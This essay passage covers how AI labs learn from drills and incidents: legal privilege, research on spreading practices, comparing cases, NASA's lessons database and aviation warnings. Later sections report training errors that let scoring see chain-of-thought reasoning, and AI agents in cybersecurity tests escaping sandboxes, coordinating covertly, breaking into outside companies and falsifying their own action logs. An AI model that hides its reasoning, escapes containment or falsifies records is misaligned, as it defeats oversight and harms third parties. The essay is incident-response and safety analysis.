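A lab's lawyers have good reason to worry about what staff write in an after-action report, because plaintiffs could use it against the lab. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation, but neither protects the underlying facts. A lab would also struggle to argue that a routine drill report was made to get legal advice, since it would hold the drill and write the report even if it needed no legal advice.

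Capital One, an American bank, lost a similar argument after a data breach in 2019. Its lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant, and the bank tried to keep it from customers who were suing. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over. Mandiant already worked for the bank under an earlier agreement, and the court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, as well as regulators and an accountant.

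Rulings like this can make companies write less. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often limit what investigators write, sometimes by asking for no written report or for one without recommendations, and restrict who inside the company may see it. This may well help in court, but it deprives engineers of information they need to prevent the next breach. The study covers real breaches, which are far more likely than drills to lead to lawsuits, so labs have less excuse for restricting drill reports in the same way.

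Leaving a fault out of the report doesn't protect the lab legally, because twelve people may have watched the drill and a court can ask them about it. A lab is in the worst position if it has known about a fault for a year and done nothing, so its best protection is to fix the fault. American hospitals have further protection because a 2005 federal law shields much of the analysis they share with approved patient safety organizations. AI labs have no clear equivalent, though legislators could create one for drills.

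In the meantime, a lab can change how it words its findings without hiding anything. Staff should record facts that engineers can use, such as "The on-call engineer could not revoke the account, and reaching a manager took 47 minutes." They should leave out guesses about liability and legal conclusions such as "We were grossly negligent," which the people at a debrief aren't qualified to reach, and send legal questions to the lawyers separately. The lawyers can have three working days to suggest wording changes, but they shouldn't be able to delete a finding or delay its corrective action.

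## Getting lessons to teams that did not take part

A lab can fix the fault a drill exposed, test the fix, and still have the same fault in other systems. The people who run those systems weren't at the debrief and may never hear about it. The closest public example from an AI lab involves a training error, not a drill.

### The same error in several places

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and they check it, either themselves or with software, for signs that a model intends to cheat or cause harm. This works only if the model hasn't learned to make the text look good.

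In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the scoring software can also read the model's chain of thought, a model that writes "I'll fake this test result" may score lower than one that fakes the result without mentioning it. Training may then teach the model to hide its intention to fake results instead of giving it up.

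Anthropic had a policy of not training on the chain of thought, and in December 2025 it added a note to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to follow this policy. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed a technical error that had let the scoring take account of the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. These episodes came disproportionately from late in training, and all of them involved simulated users asking for long reports on topics related to misuse.

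In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, reported that scoring code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of episodes. These episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic thought it plausible that the exposure had made the model somewhat better at concealing its reasoning, but didn't know. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

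Opus 4.6 therefore had both errors, and Anthropic apparently didn't know about the larger one when it reported the smaller, so it is slightly misleading to say that the fault came back. Anthropic's accounts don't give discovery dates, so the company may have finished much of Mythos Preview's training before it found either error. As far as outsiders can tell, the weak point was the search for the same fault elsewhere. Someone learned that scoring code for one kind of task could read the reasoning, and nobody found the same fault in three other areas until it had affected three models.

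Anthropic names no specific fix in its account of the larger error, though it concedes that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models." It also says it is correcting mistakes in how it builds training tasks, but it says this about a different problem, the model's reckless behavior.

The sharpest criticism came from Redwood Research, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding the smaller error. It also counts an earlier case, Claude Opus 4, but attributes that one to unclear priorities about whether to avoid training against the chain of thought. It estimates that one person could have noticed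 the larger error in Opus 4.6 in a few hours, and that a couple of weeks' work would have produced a process that caught most faulty tasks before training.

The estimate of a few hours is plausible. Suppose someone looks at exactly what the scoring software receives in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9998

If a fault affects 0.01% of episodes, a random sample of about 100 has about a 1% chance of including one of them, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 episodes. Reviewing one episode from every kind of task would work better here, because all the affected episodes involved the same kind of request. With either method, the reviewer has to know that the scoring software isn't supposed to see the reasoning.

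Redwood is less convincing on why the errors happened. It suggests that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them, but it calls this wild speculation. It also acknowledges that Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in its risk assessment, and doesn't regard the errors as typical of the company's safety work. Redwood makes a good case that an easy check would have found the larger error, but it doesn't establish that staff ignored a lesson they had already received, or that the exposure made the models harder to monitor.

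In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made it too. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of exposure automatically, scanned its past training runs, and found that some graders (AI models that score attempts) had seen the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts, though Redwood was unsure whether that was a share of the model's whole reinforcement learning.

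OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much harm. Its measure of how easy the models were to monitor stayed fairly constant during the affected training, and retraining GPT-5.4 Instant did not change it. Redwood mostly agreed but thought these tests could miss a rare effect. For example, a model might have mentioned a dangerous goal in one attempt in a thousand and then learned to stop mentioning it.

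Before OpenAI ran its scan, outsiders could easily have assumed that there was no error because none was known. A lab that finds a fault in one system should assume that similar systems have it until someone has checked them. Unlike a warning, a scan can also find the fault in teams that nobody thought to contact.

### Why good practices stay where they are

Managers have long complained that practices that work well in one part of a company don't spread to the rest. For *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) collected 271 questionnaires about 122 transfers of practices within eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. He surveyed the unit that already had the practice, the unit adopting it, and a third party.

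Szulanski divided the transfer of a practice within a company into four stages. First, the company discovers that one unit needs something another unit knows. The two units then work to transfer the practice, often adapting it. Next, the receiving unit begins to use it and runs into unexpected problems. Finally, if all goes well, the practice becomes routine. An AI lab's product team could fail at any stage. It might never learn that it needs an emergency command for disabling accounts, or it might install the command and find that it doesn't work on its own servers.

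He then compared the difficulties at each stage with nine possible barriers. His method, canonical correlation, finds the weighted combination of barriers that best matches a weighted combination of difficulties. The two combinations had a correlation of 0.87. A larger weight means that a barrier contributed more:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| The receiving unit lacks the background knowledge to recognize, absorb and use the practice | 0.53 |
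| People don't fully understand why the practice works | 0.34 |
| The two units have a distant or laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| The receiving unit lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The wider organization doesn't support transfers | 0.10 |
| The practice has no proven record | 0.09 |
| The receiving unit doesn't see the source as reliable | 0.09 |
| The source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The receiving unit is poor at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

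In Szulanski's data, missing knowledge and distant relationships were bigger obstacles than motivation, although managers usually blamed motivation, such as rivalry between divisions or refusal to use anything "not invented here." If this holds at an AI lab, a bonus for sharing lessons will probably achieve less than having the security team spend an afternoon explaining to the product team how the fault arose.

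The negative weight at the bottom of the table looks odd. Szulanski suggests that units that are good at sticking to routines may have more trouble dropping the old one. He surveyed people only four to eight months after they began using the practice, which may have been too early to see the benefits of sticking to routines.

The ranking of the smaller barriers is unreliable. The main analysis used only 87 of the questionnaires because of missing answers, and a second analysis with 142 kept the same top three barriers but changed the order of the others. Failed transfers are also underrepresented, since abandoned projects were hard to find. People whose project went badly may have blamed the relationship afterwards, so the study doesn't show what caused the trouble. It's debatable whether a distant relationship is a "knowledge" barrier, as Szulanski classifies it, because two teams that dislike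 each other may still understand the practice well.

Some lessons are also harder to transfer because of where an organization holds the knowledge, which can be in its people, its tools, or its routines for carrying out tasks. Argote and Ingram (2000), in *Knowledge transfer*, argued on theoretical grounds that knowledge held in the interactions among people, tasks and tools is the hardest to transfer, because those interactions are least likely to fit a new setting.

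Suppose the invented lab's security team has become fast at stopping a theft, partly because of a new emergency command that another team could install in a day. But the on-call engineer also calls a commander she knows well, who watches a traffic graph while she types, and only the security team has that graph. A team that copies only the command will get much less of the benefit. It also needs the graph, a commander who answers the phone, and some practice at using them together.

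Teams often want to adapt a borrowed practice before they use it. Jensen and Szulanski, in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, analyzed 122 transfers and found that adaptation made transfers across borders harder. But the difficulty may have led to the adaptation instead, since people probably make more changes to a practice that is already giving them trouble. A reasonable compromise is for the receiving team to run the original version on a dummy account first, then change one thing at a time.

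### Comparing two cases

Suppose the invented lab circulates the story of the engineer who revoked an account while copying continued through a second access key. Engineers on the product team see that their rollback tool has no access keys and dismiss the story. It contains a lesson for them about checking whether an action has worked, but they have no way of telling which details matter.

Experiments on negotiation suggest that people are more likely to apply a lesson when they compare two cases that illustrate it. *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 1999) reports on business school students who received two cases illustrating the same strategy. Students who drew an analogy between the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in their own negotiations as students who received the same cases separately.

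The researchers later tested teams in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (2003). Again, teams that compared the two cases were more likely to use the strategy in a new, face-to-face negotiation. Teams that analyzed the cases one at a time did no better than teams with no training.

Comparing two examples seems to work because it draws attention to what they share despite their different details. *Comparison versus reminding* summarizes research in which people who compared examples were more likely to describe the underlying idea without tying it to the original settings.

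A classroom negotiation is very different from an overnight emergency, and an AI lab's lessons may be harder to grasp than a bargaining strategy. Still, the finding about separate cases should worry any lab that emails everyone its after-action reports one at a time. Comparing two cases takes about half an hour, so a lab can reasonably adopt the method without waiting for a trial with engineers.

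The invented lab could pair the access-key story with one from a rollback drill in which the dashboard showed the rollback as 100% complete while the servers for three business customers were still running the flawed model. A facilitator gives a team both stories and asks what they have in common, why people believed they had succeeded, and what would have corrected them sooner. The team should write the lesson in its own words before seeing anyone else's version. The stories should have the same cause but different subjects, because a team comparing two thefts would probably draw a lesson about theft rather than the shared cause.

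### NASA's lessons database

Organizations often put their lessons into a searchable database and expect staff to consult it. NASA has run one, the Lessons Learned Information System, online since 1994, but two audits a decade apart found that NASA managers made little use of it.

GAO's *NASA*, an audit by the US Congress's investigative agency, found that in 2002 most of NASA's program and project managers couldn't identify a lesson in NASA's lessons-learned system that had helped their own project. Many had never submitted one. Managers did share lessons in project reviews, training and informal conversations, but they were unfamiliar with lessons from other NASA centers, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). GAO recommended a better search engine and more storytelling and mentoring.

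Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General concluded that the system was of "diminishing and questionable value." The auditors surveyed 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects NASA started between January 2005 and May 2011. Only 57% of the project managers had used the system, and 43% had contributed to it, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG*. The managers considered it outdated, hard to use and short of information relevant to their work. The trade publication GCN (2012) reported that the system had cost $782,000 to run the previous year.

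NASA's rules directed managers to consult and contribute to the database, so making a lab's archive compulsory probably won't be enough to get people to use it. The audits measured use of the database but didn't test whether projects that used it made fewer mistakes. NASA had also come to favor other ways of sharing knowledge, so lessons may still have spread despite low use of the database.

An archive is still worth keeping because investigators can search it to see whether a fault has happened before. But people search only when they already suspect a problem. The product team in the example had no reason to look up access keys, so it would not have found a lesson that was only filed in the archive.

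### Choosing how to send a lesson

The best method depends on what the other team needs. If software can detect or prevent the fault, the lab should build the lesson into shared tools. This is a strong corrective action, and it reaches every team that uses the tools.

For the chain-of-thought error, the lab could have one shared component remove the reasoning before any scoring software receives the attempt. A team that needed an exception would have to ask for it. To test whether such a barrier works, Redwood Research suggests altering only the reasoning in some attempts and checking whether the scores change. Scores may vary a little anyway, so the tester should first score the unaltered attempts twice. The lab can then plant a faulty task to see whether the test detects it.

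A shared tool can also give every team the same new fault. If it stops removing the reasoning after an update, the whole lab is exposed, so someone has to be responsible for it and test it regularly. Redwood notes that Anthropic's models sometimes do part of their reasoning in the answer itself, which scoring software has to read, so the tool can't remove all of it.

Lessons that depend on judgment are better passed on in person by someone who took part in the drill. An engineer from the security drill could spend two weeks on another team's on-call rota, answering its alerts and looking for the same weaknesses. This addresses two of Szulanski's largest barriers, since the receiving team gains background knowledge and a colleague it can call later. But the engineer's own team loses them for those two weeks. A lab with 20 teams can't lend out an engineer for every lesson, so it should save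 this for the systems where a slow response would do the most damage.

An easier option is to invite liaison observers, people from teams that may have the same fault, to watch the drill and attend the debrief. They should be people who go on call, even if others are easier to schedule. Before leaving, each observer writes down one way in which their own system resembles the one in the drill and one way in which it differs. They test the resemblance within a week. Two or three observers are enough, because participants may talk less freely in front of a larger audience. When observers describe the fault to their own teams, they should leave out the name of the engineer who made the mistake.

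### A lesson record

A written record can support any of these methods if it is short and tells readers what to do. This one comes from the invented lab:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lesson | After an emergency action, use a separate measurement to confirm that the harm has stopped. Don't rely on the status message of the tool that carried out the action. |
| Theft drill, March | The on-call engineer revoked an account, and the access tool showed a green tick. Copying continued through a second access key for 18 minutes. |
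| Rollback drill, June | The dashboard showed "100% complete." Servers for three business customers ran the flawed model for another two hours. |
| Cause | Both tools report success once they have sent the instruction, whether or not it has worked. |
| Applies when | Responders can't see the result directly, and the harm could continue by another route. |
| Does not apply when | The tool already measures the result itself. If checking would delay another urgent protective step, take that step first and check afterwards. |
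| Test your own system | On a dummy account or test server, run each emergency action while a second route is open. Does the tool report success? |
| Evidence so far | Two drills. The security team has added the check and passed a later night drill. No real incident has tested it. |
| Reply required | By July 15, each team with an emergency control answers "same fault," "tested, no fault," or "does not apply, because…" |
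| Owner and review | The head of infrastructure, by name. Review in January, or sooner if the lab replaces either tool. |

The conditions take up as much space as the lesson because other teams can't ask the original participants what they meant. Describing two drills keeps readers from assuming that the lesson is only about access keys. The evidence line discourages them from treating the results of two drills as a universal rule.

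The lab should ask for a test result, since a team can say "I have read this" without checking whether it has the same fault. A team that answers "does not apply" has to give a reason, and the owner can challenge it. If most teams answer "same fault," the lab should probably fix the shared tool instead of asking everyone to remember an extra step.

### Testing a team on a different version of the problem

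A team that can recite a lesson may still not recognize when it applies. The lab can test for this by giving a team that missed both original drills a problem with the same cause but different details.

In this invented example, the team runs the AI agents that carry out research tasks for the lab. Two months after comparing the two cases, it takes part in a live drill with dummy data. An agent assigned to tidy up old experiments starts deleting files that belong to other groups. The on-call engineer stops it, and the console displays "stopped." But the agent has already started a second job under a shared account, and that job keeps deleting files.

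The team passes if someone checks the storage system within five minutes and finds the continuing deletions, without a hint from a controller. Looking at the console again doesn't count. To keep the test fair, nobody mentions the earlier drills, and the scenario involves no theft or rollback.

The next inject tests whether the team also understands the lesson's limits. A message warns that a scheduled process will overwrite the only backup in two minutes. The right response is to protect the backup immediately and verify everything else later. A team that insists on confirming the deletions first has memorized the lesson without understanding when it applies.

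A team that passes the test might have passed without hearing the lesson. A lab usually can't train all its teams at once, so it can train them in random order and test some before their session. Suppose three of four trained teams pass and one of four untrained teams does. Even if the training had no effect, trained teams would do at least this much better by chance about 24% of the time (17/70). The lab should therefore combine results from several lessons before deciding that its method works. In the debrief, it can also ask the teams that passed what made them check.

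### Secrets inside the lab

AI labs restrict information about model training and security even among their own staff, often for good reasons. This can keep a team from getting the fact it needs to judge whether a lesson applies. Redwood Research had this problem when it reviewed OpenAI's error from the outside. The harm the exposure could have done depended heavily on how much reinforcement learning was involved, which OpenAI didn't publish because it was commercially sensitive.

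A lab can often share a lesson without revealing confidential details. "Scoring software can read the chain of thought" is enough for another group to start checking, and it doesn't disclose the tasks or how the scoring works. The lab can also use an automatic test that returns only a pass or a fail. If neither is enough, each restricted group can have a member with permission to read the full account and reply on the group's behalf. That person also has to share the restricted group's lessons with other teams, or they won't learn of faults the group discovers.

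A lab can share lessons more freely with its staff than with the public. Anthropic redacted parts of its public risk update but made the redacted text available to its internal Stress-Testing Team and to its technical employees more broadly. A description of a security hole should go to fewer people than that, at least until someone has fixed it.

### Reorganizations

If the lab sends a lesson to "the evaluation team," the lesson can get lost when that team splits in two. Attaching lessons to systems is safer because a system usually still has an owner after a reorganization. The lab can keep the record beside the system's code and in its launch checklist, and it should require new owners to see the open lessons before they accept the system.

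Reorganizations also break up the close working relationships that seem to help practices spread, but they move people who know about old faults into teams that don't. A manager can take ten minutes to ask each new arrival which emergency faults their last team found and whether the new team might have them too.

### Lessons applied too widely

A sound lesson can do harm when another team applies it too widely. For example, acting fast helps in a theft but can backfire when a test result is in dispute.

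Research on political predictions offers some indirect evidence about who is most likely to make this kind of mistake. In four studies with 1,282 participants, *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* tested whether exposure to a supposed lesson from history changed people's predictions about a current event. On average across all participants, the effect was close to zero. Among people who knew relatively little about the current event, the effect was small, with a correlation of about 0.12 in size, or 1% to 2% of the variation in their predictions.

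Engineers judging a computer system may behave differently, and such a small effect is no reason to stop sharing lessons. But teams that receive a lesson often know little about the system it came from. Before acting on it, they should name one important difference between that system and their own, and ask the record's owner whether the difference matters. If nobody knows, the team should test the lesson on a dummy system before changing its emergency plan.

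### Reaching AI agents

Lessons now need to reach AI agents as well as people. By April 2026, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other work, much of it autonomous. An agent that writes scoring software could repeat the chain-of-thought error as easily as a person. Redwood Research expects such mistakes to become more likely as labs hand more of their development work to AI, because current models mainly try to do well in ways that someone might check.

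An agent that starts each task afresh won't remember a debrief. The lab can easily add the lesson record to the files the agent reads before starting, but the agent may overlook or misapply it. An automatic check is more dependable. For example, the lab can require every training task, whether written by a person or an agent, to pass the test for exposed reasoning before it is used. Agents shouldn't be able to change or switch off the check.

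A lab can also train the lesson into the model. During early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw it take more access than it should have, exceed the scope of its tasks, and destroy things while cleaning up or working around obstacles. The company added training tasks that tempt the model to do these things and penalize it when it does. In some tasks, the misbehavior has already happened, which trains the model to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse.

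Anthropic deliberately made these tasks different from both its tests and the situations in which staff had seen the behavior. Any improvement in those situations would have to come from the model applying the lesson to something new, much as a human team must when an old problem appears in a different form. Anthropic doesn't report how much the training helped in everyday use, so a lab should keep its automatic checks as well.

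Training a model on the drills themselves would be a mistake. Redwood warns that training on test scenarios, or on examples that superficially resemble them, may make a model better at recognizing when it is being tested. An agent could then behave well in every drill but badly in a real emergency. Anthropic keeps public test data out of training by filtering for "canary strings," unique text that marks documents to exclude. A lab can put a similar marker in every drill script and after-action report, and write separate training examples for the lessons it wants its agents to learn.

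## Sharing lessons between companies and with governments

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests in which they should have attacked only practice targets. These tests measure how well a model can attack computers, and companies usually run them with some normal safeguards switched off. Because four companies had similar incidents within months, the break-ins are the best evidence so far on whether AI companies learn from each other's mistakes.

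### When the break-ins happened and when they came out

OpenAI's problems began in May, two months before its models reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents in separate training runs began leaving each other messages in a shared service that supplied them with software. By May 26, some agents had used the service to reach the internet, which they were not supposed to have access to. An internal team noticed both problems at about that time.

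On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents' activity brought the service down on July 4. Responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise, rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

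Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents. The two companies compared notes on July 20 and found the same stolen credentials and outside account in both investigations. OpenAI made its own announcement on July 21.

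That announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. They notified the affected organizations on July 27. The two they reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found the January incident that its first scan had missed. In September, Anthropic reported that it had then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

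Meta confirmed a break-in on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

| Developer | Break-in | Public disclosure | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | September | 8 months |
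| Anthropic, first three incidents | April or later | July 30 | Up to 4 months |
| Google | May | September | 4 months |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 21 | 8 to 10 days |

The earliest known break-in was therefore among the last to become public.

### Would an earlier warning have helped?

Most of these cases involved the same outside testing company, Irregular. It ran the environments in Anthropic's and Meta's cases and in a separate OpenAI case disclosed on August 4, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). Google's break-ins also happened in an Irregular test. Anthropic and Meta both blamed a misconfiguration that left internet access open.

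If someone had noticed the January break-in and told Irregular, a check of its test machines might well have prevented the incidents in April and May. The public accounts don't establish that every case had exactly the same fault, but testing whether a supposedly sealed machine could reach the internet would have caught any version of it. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July, so an agreement to share lessons would have been useless in January.

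Sharing is more valuable when several companies are looking for the same faults. Suppose four companies use the same faulty test environment, and each independently has a 10% chance of noticing the fault in a given month. If any company that notices it warns the other three, each company's chance of knowing by the end of the month rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

The Hugging Face break-in is the incident that an existing warning had the best chance of preventing, and OpenAI already had that warning. One team had seen the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what these signs meant. Fixing the known software flaws wasn't enough, because the agents found new ones. To prevent the break-in, someone also had to recognize that the agents were cooperating to get out, and keep the tests stopped.

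A warning from OpenAI in late May would have come too late to prevent the January and April incidents, and probably Google's. But it could have prompted Anthropic's review eight weeks sooner, and perhaps prevented any Anthropic incidents that happened after May.

OpenAI did send one warning quickly. On July 6, the day after responders investigated the outage, it reported a software flaw to JFrog, which makes the shared service. Software companies have long had established ways to report flaws to each other, but AI companies have no equally settled practice for telling each other that their agents have started cooperating to escape a test.

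### What the companies changed

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger isolation for tests and clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can restart it. Software must now monitor the reasoning of the company's more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on June 27 the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

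OpenAI is also working on a stronger corrective action, software that would end a test if nobody answered the alert. Its announcement doesn't mention drilling the 30-minute rule with a real night crew, so the rule still needs to be tested.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI tested it on an incident it had already studied closely, and had tuned the monitoring for its retrospective reviews to detect this kind of behavior.

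Anthropic's later findings give another reason for caution. When it tested new monitors on its own incidents, those that reviewed a model's reasoning after the fact missed the most worrying case. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated that claim as true. Anthropic's separate live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior. This matters to any lab that relies on reading its models' reasoning, and such a lab would not have learned it from OpenAI's report.

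Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, check that the task can be solved, and monitor the model in real time, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also asks them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of saying that it has no access, since that could turn out to be false.

The advice about solvable tasks fits OpenAI's experience. In OpenAI's test, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. But Anthropic may have reached the same conclusion independently, because its own models had also looked elsewhere when they couldn't reach their targets. Anthropic's new safety tests are clearer evidence of learning between the companies. Some of these tests imitate parts of the Hugging Face incident,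 and Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing the details that made this possible.

Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of its own incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. A lab that read only the July account might have closed its internet connections without testing its models for recklessness. Early warnings are still worth sending, but they should separate facts from explanations, and the sender should tell every recipient when the explanation changes.

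Meta and Google provide less for other labs to learn from. Meta's statement in Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* attributes the access to Irregular's misconfiguration. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular said there were no "current open issues." Neither statement describes a check that other labs could run on their own systems.

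### What outside investigators added

In its first announcement, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get test answers. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained the answers. A lab that accepted the first explanation might hide its answer keys better without addressing the agents' interest in the scorer.

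METR also counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Some experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained small falsified entries. After an incident involving AI agents, investigators should therefore compare the agents' records with logs that the agents couldn't alter, rather than treat computer logs as neutral evidence, as debriefs often do.

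The investigation had serious limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the main model involved. They had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgment about drafting and redactions.

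The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response, so METR could explain what the agents did but not why the May observation did not reach the people handling the July outage. The second question is at least as important for a lab trying to improve its emergency response. OpenAI says it is still conducting its own review of that process.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked for more access in future investigations, including the ability to run every model involved and to interview staff. METR's agreement with Anthropic, which partly meets this request, runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026.

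### Why companies hold back

The law may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

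They wrote in July, when outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's evidence of falsified records makes deception easier to argue, but the last condition is still doubtful. A company may need weeks to investigate whether it had to report an incident, although one purpose of a report is to prompt others to investigate. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of unexpected events and safety failures before anyone is hurt, with a brief notice first and the details later.

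Other labs may not get a warning even if a company reports an incident perfectly to a state agency. Some state laws restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. From 2027, California will publish anonymized incident summaries once a year, which may help researchers but is far too slow to warn other labs.

Security is a good reason to withhold some details. Anthropic released the record of one incident but withheld the others to protect the organizations involved. Competition is a weaker reason, but it also affects what companies publish. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's own report also omitted the exact prompt it had given the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

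Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release details so others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Hugging Face's own report included code and evidence from its systems, and Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's.

Lawsuits make it riskier for labs to be frank about incidents. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. In August, OpenAI's technical report had said that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's announcement the same day said "should have." The second wording is more useful to other labs as a lesson, but also more useful to a plaintiff.

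States still have reason to sue, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes companies to prevent harm, and a company that hides a break-in may face a worse lawsuit later. But if lawmakers want early warnings, they could limit how those warnings can be used in court while leaving companies liable for the harm.

### The channels that exist

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has a channel for this. In March 2025, it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members may have used the channel privately in 2026. But Anthropic says it began its review in response to the incident OpenAI had disclosed, so OpenAI's public disclosure seems to have been enough to get another lab to act.

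A testing company that several labs share could warn them faster than the labs or governments could. Irregular counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients, so it could have told all three to check the same setting on the same afternoon. Contracts often restrict what a supplier may tell one client about another. Labs should change these contracts so that a tester must warn every client within a day of finding a containment fault, without naming the client where it happened.

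Governments can also share their own incidents. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during tests in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. According to EDRM, the institute said the attempts had failed and found no real-world harm. Publishing this warned other testers about a risk that sealing the environment wouldn't remove.

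In January 2025, the US agency CISA published a playbook, based on its June and September 2024 exercises, on how companies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents. The playbook relies partly on protections in a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. That law lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025, so lawyers should check its status before a lab depends on it.

Newer joint exercises have mostly had other purposes. In 2025, for example, an international network of government AI institutes jointly tested AI agents, but did not test anyone's emergency response. No public exercise appears to have rehearsed the problem OpenAI and Hugging Face had in July, when each company held half of the evidence. Such an exercise could give one company an alert about its agents and another a list of stolen credentials, then measure how long they take to realize they are investigating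 the same incident.

### How aviation and nuclear power share warnings

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes identifying details and issues alerts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system but doesn't run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. Accidents and crimes aren't covered.

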